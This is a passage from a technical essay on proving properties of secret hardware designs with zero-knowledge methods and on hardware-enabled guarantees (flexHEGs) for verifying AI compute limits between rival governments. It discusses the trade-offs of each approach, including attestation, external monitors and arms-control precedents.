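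A ranking function assigns every state a number or infinity. Initial states must have finite values, and no transition may raise the value, so the machine can never reach a state marked infinity. For the three-bit counter that returns to 0 after 3 and must never hold 5, the seller could assign 0 to states 0 through 3 and infinity to states 4 through 7. This ranking function expresses the invariant that the counter is at most 3.

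Both sides can work out from the public function everything the secret design must not contain. The counter must not start at 4, 5, 6 or 7, and it must not have any of the 16 transitions from the four lower states to the four higher ones. The seller represents the transition relation by a secret polynomial with one point for each of the 64 pairs of states. At each point, its value is 1 if the counter has that transition and 0 if it does not. The seller then proves that the committed polynomial is 0 at the 16 forbidden points, and does the same for the initial states. The checker doesn't find out which of the other 48 transitions exist.

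The numbers themselves are needed for properties such as "the machine never waits forever". Berrang and colleagues use the example of a computer that tries to open a network connection. It sends a message, waits for a random time below a limit, and tries again with twice the limit, making at most three attempts. While it waits, the ranking function is

513 − 256 × (attempts completed) + (delay remaining).

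The value falls as the delay runs down. When an attempt fails, the value drops by 256 and the new delay adds back at most 255, so the value still falls. A whole number that can't go below zero can't keep falling forever, so the waiting must end.

The version just described, which Berrang and colleagues call explicit, works for any finite state machine. The proof stays tiny whatever the machine's size, but preparing it requires going through pairs of states, and the number of pairs grows as the square of the number of states. Within two hours, the explicit scheme could handle machines with up to about 4,000 (2^12) states. Most of that time went into listing the forbidden transitions.

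The symbolic scheme avoids the list by describing the system with linear inequalities. Suppose a secret rule implies that the next value n is at most 3, and the public condition for a violation is that n is at least 5, which can be written as −n ≤ −5. Adding n ≤ 3 and −n ≤ −5 gives 0 ≤ −2, which is false, so the violation can't occur. By Farkas' lemma, any set of linear inequalities with no solution gives a similar contradiction when each inequality is multiplied by a suitable non-negative number and the results are added. The seller keeps the rule and the multipliers secret and proves that this weighted sum is contradictory.

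This scheme reached about two million (2^21) states in a model of how a computer requests a network address. The seller took about 25 minutes to produce the proof, and checking it took 3 minutes. A version with a hundredth as many states took just as long, because the time depends on how many inequality statements the seller has to prove, and both versions had 2,847. A scheduler for five processes has only about 1,200 states but led to 38,427 statements, and the seller's program ran out of memory.

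All of these examples are protocols, not chips. A register file typical of a small processor has 32 words of 32 bits. That is 1,024 bits, or 2^1024 possible states, whereas 2^21 states correspond to only 21 bits. The explicit scheme could never list that many states. The symbolic scheme wouldn't have to, so the number of states doesn't rule it out. But the number of statements grows with the number of rules in the design, and bit-by-bit logic such as XOR would probably have to be split into many cases.

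Both schemes have a weakness similar to the gap in ZK-CEC. A seller could commit to a system with no transitions, and the proof would succeed because nothing forbidden could happen. A real circuit always has a next state, so a checker who never sees the design would also need a proof that every state has a successor for every input.

Zero-Knowledge Model Checking is more practical for public use because the seller prepares one proof that any number of people can check. ZK-CEC is a live exchange that convinces only the buyer who takes part. A recording of the exchange would prove nothing to a third person, because the buyer knows Δ and can use it to open a commitment to any value.

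### Test inputs, joint computation and secrecy agreements

Earlier methods for protecting a seller's design relied on testing. *Pythia*, by Mouris and Tsoutsos, presents a framework in which the buyer chooses test inputs and the seller proves in zero knowledge that the outputs came from running a secret list of gates on those inputs. Each run also produces a keyed fingerprint of the list, so the seller can't switch circuits between tests. *zk-Sherlock*, by Mouris, Gouert and Tsoutsos (2022), uses a similar approach to look for hardware Trojans. According to Shen and colleagues, it lets the buyer examine how often each wire changes value during the tests. A wire that almost never changes might be part of a Trojan with a rare trigger.

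The main argument for ZK-CEC is that it covers every input, unlike testing, but this argument is weaker for circuits small enough to test completely. Among the circuits in Shen and colleagues' experiments, an AES S-box has only 256 possible inputs and a 6-bit multiplier has 4,096. A buyer could in principle have the seller run all of them in zero knowledge, which would be a complete proof. It would also rule out the forgery with "not a" and "not d", because a list of gates always produces an output. Formal proof becomes necessary when there are too many inputs to try, and so far ZK-CEC has handled that many only for the easier kinds of circuit.

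BlindMarket also protects the buyer's secrets. Liu and colleagues point out that a buyer's questions can reveal what product the buyer is planning, and a seller who learns this may raise the price. Their system uses secure two-party computation, in which both sides contribute private data and learn only the result. The buyer picks a design from the seller's catalog without revealing which one, and a SAT solver working on encrypted data checks it against the buyer's secret property.

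BlindMarket verified 12 of 13 designs, including one with a known Trojan, but it has to search for the proof under encryption. In ZK-CEC, the seller finds the proof in the ordinary way and only the checking is encrypted. BlindMarket's standard solver took more than 14 hours on a state machine with 111 lines of code. Removing the parts that didn't affect the property cut this to 44 minutes, but this requires the buyer to tell the seller which signal the property is about. BlindMarket checks only a limited number of clock cycles. It also assumes that both sides follow the protocol, so a dishonest seller could enter a different design.

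The usual alternative is to show the design to a reviewer who signs a secrecy agreement. Unlike the cryptographic methods, a reviewer can notice gaps in the specification, as happened in the Viper review. A reviewer can also handle designs far too large for those methods. But the reviewer will remember the design, so the seller has to rely on their discretion and on a court that would enforce the agreement. For a large block sold between companies in the same legal system, a secrecy agreement is still more practical. The cryptographic methods are more promising for small, critical circuits whose owners can't agree with the buyer on a reviewer.

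### What the checker still has to trust

ZK-CEC and Zero-Knowledge Model Checking both require a public specification. The AES S-box already has one, but NVIDIA would have to publish the exact arithmetic of its tensor cores before it could prove that a secret implementation follows it.

A short security rule is easier to publish. Shen and colleagues expect their approach to work for other public properties, such as the rule from the decoy example that "start" is never 1 while "ok" is 0. But someone also has to confirm that the wire called "start" is the one that starts the processor. This is easy for the pins of a licensed block, because the buyer will connect them and would notice if the labels were wrong. Inside a secret chip, the checker must rely on the seller to say what each wire does, and the seller could give the name "start" to a harmless wire.

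The certificate can reveal part of the design. Anyone who reads the ranking function for the network connection can see that the computer makes at most three attempts. In an extreme case, the specification and the certificate together might determine the whole system, and the cryptography would then protect nothing. Berrang and colleagues let the user choose a certificate that reveals little, and describe how to do this systematically as an open problem.

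The proofs also rest on cryptographic assumptions. ZK-CEC requires the buyer to keep Δ secret. The explicit version of Zero-Knowledge Model Checking requires someone to generate public parameters from a secret number and then destroy the number, since anyone who kept it could forge proofs. The standard precaution is to have many people each contribute part of the number, so that all of them would have to cooperate to forge a proof. The symbolic version depends on the difficulty of computing discrete logarithms. A large quantum computer could compute them, which would allow a dishonest seller to forge proofs, although the commitments would still hide the designs.

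Finally, a commitment, like a hash, ties the seller to a particular design file, but it doesn't show that a finished chip was made from that file. A company that licenses a block receives the file when the seller opens the commitment, and can build its own chip from it. But a company or government that buys finished GPUs receives only silicon, and an inspector who compares that silicon with the committed file has to see the layout that the proof was meant to keep secret.

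## Evidence that rival states could both accept

Suppose two rival governments agree that neither will train an AI model with more than 10^26 operations, and that the chips in their data centers will report what they have computed. Each government has to judge reports from hardware that its rival operates and may have designed and manufactured. Baker and colleagues assume that the designer, the foundry, the cloud company and the user may all be working together, on government orders, to deceive the checker. Unlike a hospital, a government that suspects NVIDIA can't rely on the company to compare a chip's layout with its RTL.

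The state under inspection also has reasons to be suspicious. Measuring equipment can be used to spy, and hardware that enforces rules could also be used to switch off a country's computers, which is part of what China's regulator feared from the H20. Harack and colleagues warn that even power readings can leak data despite confidential computing if they are taken from a GPU 1,000 times a second, although totals over longer periods should be safe. The evidence therefore has to convince the inspecting state that the reports are true and the inspected state that the equipment only reports.

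### A small open processor beside a closed accelerator

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are a detailed proposal for meeting both demands. The idea came from David Dalrymple, and ARIA commissioned three reports that develop it. The first, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), describes a sealed enclosure that holds one or more accelerators and the guarantee processor mentioned earlier, a much smaller chip whose design anyone can read.

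In the strongest version, which Petrie and Aarne call an interlock, all the accelerator's data pass through the guarantee processor, so the accelerator's own design can stay secret. This processor records the work and signs short statements about it, such as "this model took fewer than 10^26 operations", so the rival state doesn't see the code, the data or the exact count.

Even that statement takes some care to produce, because a large training run uses thousands of chips and the usage counter discussed earlier recorded the work of only one. Once chips exchange results, simply adding their counts can count the same work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its own result back. That result took 3,000 operations in total. But if each chip keeps a single running total, A adds the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and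 records 5,000.

Petrie and Aarne solve this with a table that has one row for each chip. B's table lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. When A receives this table, it compares it with its own and keeps the larger number in each row instead of adding the two, so the total remains 3,000. A table for a million chips takes up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators exchange.

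A developer could evade the limit by stopping a run when it reaches the limit, exporting the half-trained model and loading it into another run as training data. To counter this, the guarantee processors could reject outside data unless an auditor has vouched for the data or the data have been on record for, say, three months. A developer could still reach 10^27 operations through ten runs of 10^26, but the nine waits between runs would add 27 months.

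### Which claims depend on the accelerator

An interlock can monitor only what crosses the accelerator's boundary. The counting scheme assumes that each guarantee processor has a count of the operations its own accelerator has performed. The processor could read the accelerator's performance counters, examine the programs sent to the accelerator, or estimate the count from power consumption. However, the accelerator could be rigged to falsify its counters or run something other than the program it received.

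| Claim | What the guarantee processor can establish | What remains in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| These chips worked as one cluster | Which chips exchanged data through it | Whether the accelerator has another connection |
| This result came from this calculation | That a random part of the calculation gives the same answer | Whether the accelerator supplied its real data for the check |
| The run stayed below the limit | The sum of the counts from all chips | Whether each chip's own count is right |
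| The chips did no other work | How long they ran and how much power they used | Whether the chips are faster than their maker admits |

Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to be powerful enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 processing blocks on a Blackwell GPU. If it checks one in 192 results at random and the accelerator falsifies 600, the chance that all 600 escape detection is (191/192)^600, or about 4%. These checks are good at detecting false results, but not undeclared work by an accelerator that also returns correct results. To compare results exactly, the guarantee processor would also need one of the arithmetic models described earlier.

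### What engineers could prove

In the third report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider the guarantee processor's logic, firmware and software suited to formal verification. Engineers could start from open designs such as OpenTitan, Caliptra and seL4, an operating-system kernel with a published proof of correctness. The report treats the enclosure as unsuited to formal verification because physical defenses are a less established science. The accelerator would remain closed and, as far as outsiders know, unproved.

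The rule for accepting updates shows what a proof about the guarantee processor might cover. Petrie and Aarne give a short program that accepts new firmware only if at least k of n authorized parties have signed it. The property to prove is:

if the program accepts a file, at least k different names on the list have valid signatures on that file.

The program records which names it has counted. Without that step, one party could sign k times, and a proof attempt would expose the mistake.

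Even with a valid proof of this property, one government might control two names on the list. Updates can also change the list or lower k, so the proof establishes who must approve the next update but not later ones.

None of this helps if the owner can rewire the accelerator to bypass the guarantee processor. For reports about past work, Petrie and Aarne think a tamper-evident enclosure is enough, perhaps with seals and cameras like those used to monitor nuclear material. For guarantees about future work, the enclosure also has to disable the accelerator before an attacker can bypass the guarantee processor. A mesh of fine wires could detect a cut, and charged capacitors could then destroy the chip with a voltage surge. The enclosure also has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat from a B200. Petrie and Aarne expect that a capable state could break into the best enclosures available today,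 so inspectors would still have to visit.

### Who approves an update

Whoever signs the updates to the chips' rules can decide what the chips may do. In Aarne and Petrie's basic arrangement, a few major states or blocs must all sign each new set of rules. Each set expires after perhaps three months, and a chip without a current set stops working, so nobody can keep using the old rules.

If every approver must sign, any one of them could stop everyone's chips by refusing. A state that had secretly broken the protection on its own chips would have a strong motive to refuse. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that a smaller number of approvers could extend the life of the current version. If one signature is enough for an extension, a state could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for some of its data centers. If two out of three are needed, two states can threaten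 the third with a shutdown.

Supermajority voting has a similar problem. Major states would probably demand a veto, and smaller ones might have to share one. If a rule needs k of n votes to pass, a state needs n − k + 1 votes to block it alone. For example, if six of nine votes are required, a state needs four. Aarne and Petrie give the number as n − k, which would be three here, but the other states would then have the six votes needed to pass the rule.

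Dalrymple originally planned to limit this power in the hardware itself. The chips would enforce agreed rules without reporting to anyone, and the rules would forbid later updates that added surveillance. Petrie and colleagues concluded that this probably isn't feasible, at least for early versions. Engineers would need a formal language that defined "backdoor" and "phoning home" exactly, and a bottom layer of firmware that would have to be correct from the start because nobody could change it. Many rules that governments want also depend on facts a chip can't observe. For example, a program that searches software for weaknesses looks the same to the chip whether its user plans to repair them or exploit them.

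The alternative that Petrie and colleagues consider closest to the spirit of the plan has no forced updates. The chips report which rules they have followed, and the other state decides how to respond if they report a violation or stop reporting. This version gives up automatic enforcement, but it also removes the off switch, which makes it the one that two mutually suspicious governments are most likely to accept.

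### Trusting the chip or watching it from outside

The accelerator could also generate evidence about itself, through security features such as secure boot, which lets only approved firmware start. Baker and colleagues set out what a suspicious state would need before it could believe this evidence. The designer would have to disclose the relevant parts of the design, from the software down to the logic gates. Inspectors would confirm that the disclosed design is the one in use, by checking the software's signatures and by dismantling sampled chips or watching their manufacture. Specialists would look for flaws using formal proofs, ordinary tests and simulated attacks. Someone would then repair any flaws, or the two states would stop relying on the affected chips.

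Attestation is also harder between rivals, because a rival state can't trust the list of expected hashes from NVIDIA, the chip's designer. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two states produce the expected values together, by simulating a correct start-up on a system that protects both sides' secrets. The states would also have to revoke the manufacturer's authority to sign new firmware. And since no earlier code checks the first boot code, inspectors might have to photograph the memory that holds it.

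Repair could be the most expensive step, because a flaw in the silicon may mean buying new chips. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

Baker and colleagues also doubt that AI chips would do well in the tests. They report that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security module. In 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technology, though that count is weaker evidence because it also rises when people look harder. Security specialists told Baker and colleagues that chip companies rarely hire leading outside laboratories to attack their products, and that they resist protections that reduce speed. Baker and colleagues also criticize NVIDIA's GPUs for lacking a dedicated security module. This is hard to reconcile with the separate security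 processors that Gu and colleagues traced on the H100, although those are closed designs too.

Baker and colleagues see advantages in devices separate from the GPU, such as taps on network cables and sensors for power consumption. States can add these devices to existing data centers, choose who supplies them, and design them for security rather than speed. They can also replace a flawed device without replacing the GPU.

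An outside device is less precise because it has to infer what the chip did. If the estimate for a data center that performs 10^27 operations could be wrong by 5%, a training run of 5 × 10^25 operations could go unnoticed. As algorithms improve, a hidden run of the same size can produce a more capable model. The devices closest to the chips would detect the most, but installing them means modifying proprietary hardware, and monitoring every chip would take millions of them.

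Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also favor separate devices, because new features in AI chips would take years to design and spread. They think simple external devices might be ready after as little as several months of focused work. Factories that use older processes could make these devices, and rivals could watch the production. Baker and colleagues are less confident and expect that states could evade both approaches until research makes substantial progress.

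The two groups differ more clearly on the confidential computing that existing GPUs already have. Harack and colleagues think it could cover an important share of AI computing fairly soon, although they acknowledge that NVIDIA didn't design the H100's version to resist sophisticated physical attacks. As a second route, they propose network hardware that produces commitments to all the data passing through it. The inspected state would later take the data to a neutral data center that both states had built and secured. There the rival could confirm that the data match the commitments, then run secret tests on the data without seeing the data itself.

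Neither state would have to trust the other's network hardware, because each could install its own device on the same cable. Both devices would compute the same commitments, but only the inspected state's device would keep a readable copy of the data. If the commitments differed, both sides would know at once that something was wrong. The rival's device would still handle the data, so the inspected state would have to make sure that only commitments could leave that device.

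The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's plan, described earlier, requires less trust in fast hardware. Its small trusted components seem the best fit for formal verification, because a component that only hashes, compares and forwards data can be simple. It might not need to be fast either. Harack and colleagues cite calculations by researchers at the institute that a model answering questions needs very little bandwidth to the outside world.

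### What arms control offers

Nuclear inspections involve the same mutual distrust. Radiation from a warhead can show that it is genuine, but it also reveals design secrets. Researchers have therefore built devices called information barriers, which analyze the radiation internally and display only a pass or a fail. Both sides have to trust the device: the host country that it leaks nothing else, and the inspector that the display isn't rigged.

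One way to satisfy both states is for them to design the verification equipment together. Harack and colleagues point out that American and Soviet technical teams worked together on nuclear verification during the Cold War. The 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles relied on equipment that let the United States confirm that missiles leaving a Soviet plant complied. Work on that equipment began years before the treaty was signed, and work on equipment for AI chips would probably need to start similarly early.

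Reviewing a finished design isn't always enough, because the specification itself can contain a weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention the suspicion that America's National Security Agency planted one in a standard for generating random numbers. A chip that followed that standard exactly could have been formally proved correct and still produced numbers the agency could predict. When rivals design something together, each can ask the other to justify every choice.

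If the two blocs can't cooperate that closely, each could build its own guarantee processor to the same specification. The device would contain both processors and lock down whenever their outputs differed. Neither bloc could then forge a report alone, but either could stop the accelerator by altering its own processor's output.

Random selection protects against tampering with individual units. Suppose one state supplies ten copies of a measuring device, and the other picks one at random to use and takes the remaining nine apart. Assuming its inspectors can recognize a rigged device, they have a 1 in 10 chance of missing a single rigged copy. If two or more are rigged, they will find at least one.

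In 2019 the physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser tried to make that recognition easier with a prototype information barrier built around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II. The chip's manufacturer is very unlikely to have planned a backdoor for warhead inspections decades later. The chip also has only a few thousand transistors, which are large enough to see under an ordinary microscope.

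These methods would work best at a few critical points, such as the exit of a neutral data center. A 6502 processor running at its original speed of about a million cycles a second can handle at most about a megabyte a second. A modern network card moves 100 gigabytes a second, at least 100,000 times as much. The 6502 therefore couldn't monitor a cluster, but it could relay a yes-or-no verdict.

Inspectors can't destroy nine devices for every one they install when a million accelerators need them. Aarne and Petrie instead suggest testing about one finished device in 1,000. At that rate, inspectors have a 63% chance of testing at least one altered device if a batch contains 1,000 of them, but a single altered device would almost certainly go untested. Aarne and Petrie also suggest assigning devices to customers at random, so that a state couldn't steer an altered batch to its own data centers.

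Inspecting a data center is less likely to expose secrets by accident than inspecting a missile plant. Harack and colleagues argue that an inspector walking through a data center sees little besides racks and cables, whereas a visit to a military site can reveal a lot unintentionally. But AI software changes constantly, unlike a missile, which stays the same after its inspection. If the guarantee processor needs new firmware every three months, the two states have to agree on a partly new measuring device each time.

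### Trade secrets, attackers and laboratories

Chip companies would object to disclosing their designs. Baker and colleagues reply that customers might pay for the added confidence, and that thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading designs. The second argument is weak, since a company that has lost some files can still have a great deal left to protect. The flexHEG proposal addresses the objection better, because the guarantee processor contains no trade secrets and the accelerator can stay closed. But the doubts in the table above arise because the accelerator is closed, so a state that wants them removed still has to ask for its design to be disclosed.

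Publishing the design of a security device also helps people who want to break it. For digital logic, the case for openness is still strong. A specialist told Baker and colleagues that one hardware laboratory does 90% of its attack research on open systems, because they are easier to study and their developers are more willing to make changes. Harack and colleagues would add cash rewards for anyone who finds a flaw. Openness is harder to justify for enclosures. Petrie and Aarne report that makers of tamper-resistant hardware commonly rely on secrecy, because attackers have the advantage in this area. Publishing a flaw in an enclosure could expose every unit already in use, and a software update can't repair them.

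Any government with a computer and the published files can check a formal proof, but few can dismantle a modern chip and read its circuits. A small state would have to rely on someone else's laboratory to learn whether the silicon matches the verified design. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states outside two rival blocs could trust a device containing a processor from each, as long as they believed that the blocs weren't colluding. That might satisfy a country with ties to both blocs, but not one that fears they will reach an agreement at its expense.

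### Prototypes and funding

Little of this equipment exists. An early flexHEG prototype relies on high-resolution power measurements, which an inspected state might reject because they could leak information. Petrie and Aarne estimated in 2025 that a full development program would cost $10 million to $100 million. They wanted systems ready for large-scale use by 2027, but expected deployment to take two to four years even if the devices were easy to retrofit to existing hardware. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants for flexHEGs in 2024 and another $2 million to $10 million, announced in 2025, for hardware mechanisms more broadly.

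Baker and colleagues describe a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined used confidential computing to run safety tests while protecting both the model and the test questions. The participants were cooperating, so the pilot didn't test whether the hardware could withstand an owner determined to cheat.

Governments have done little to create demand for such evidence. In January 2025 the United States issued an export rule that, as Petrie and colleagues describe it, required extensive security measures at certain foreign data centers running American models. The Trump administration withdrew it that May. Two initiatives from 2026, both described earlier, do seek proofs: ARIA's call for security-critical components and the draft scale of evidence for contractors to the US Department of War. Both are aimed at suppliers who want the money and so have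 a reason to cooperate. An agreement between rivals would also need evidence from companies whose own government might order them to withhold it.
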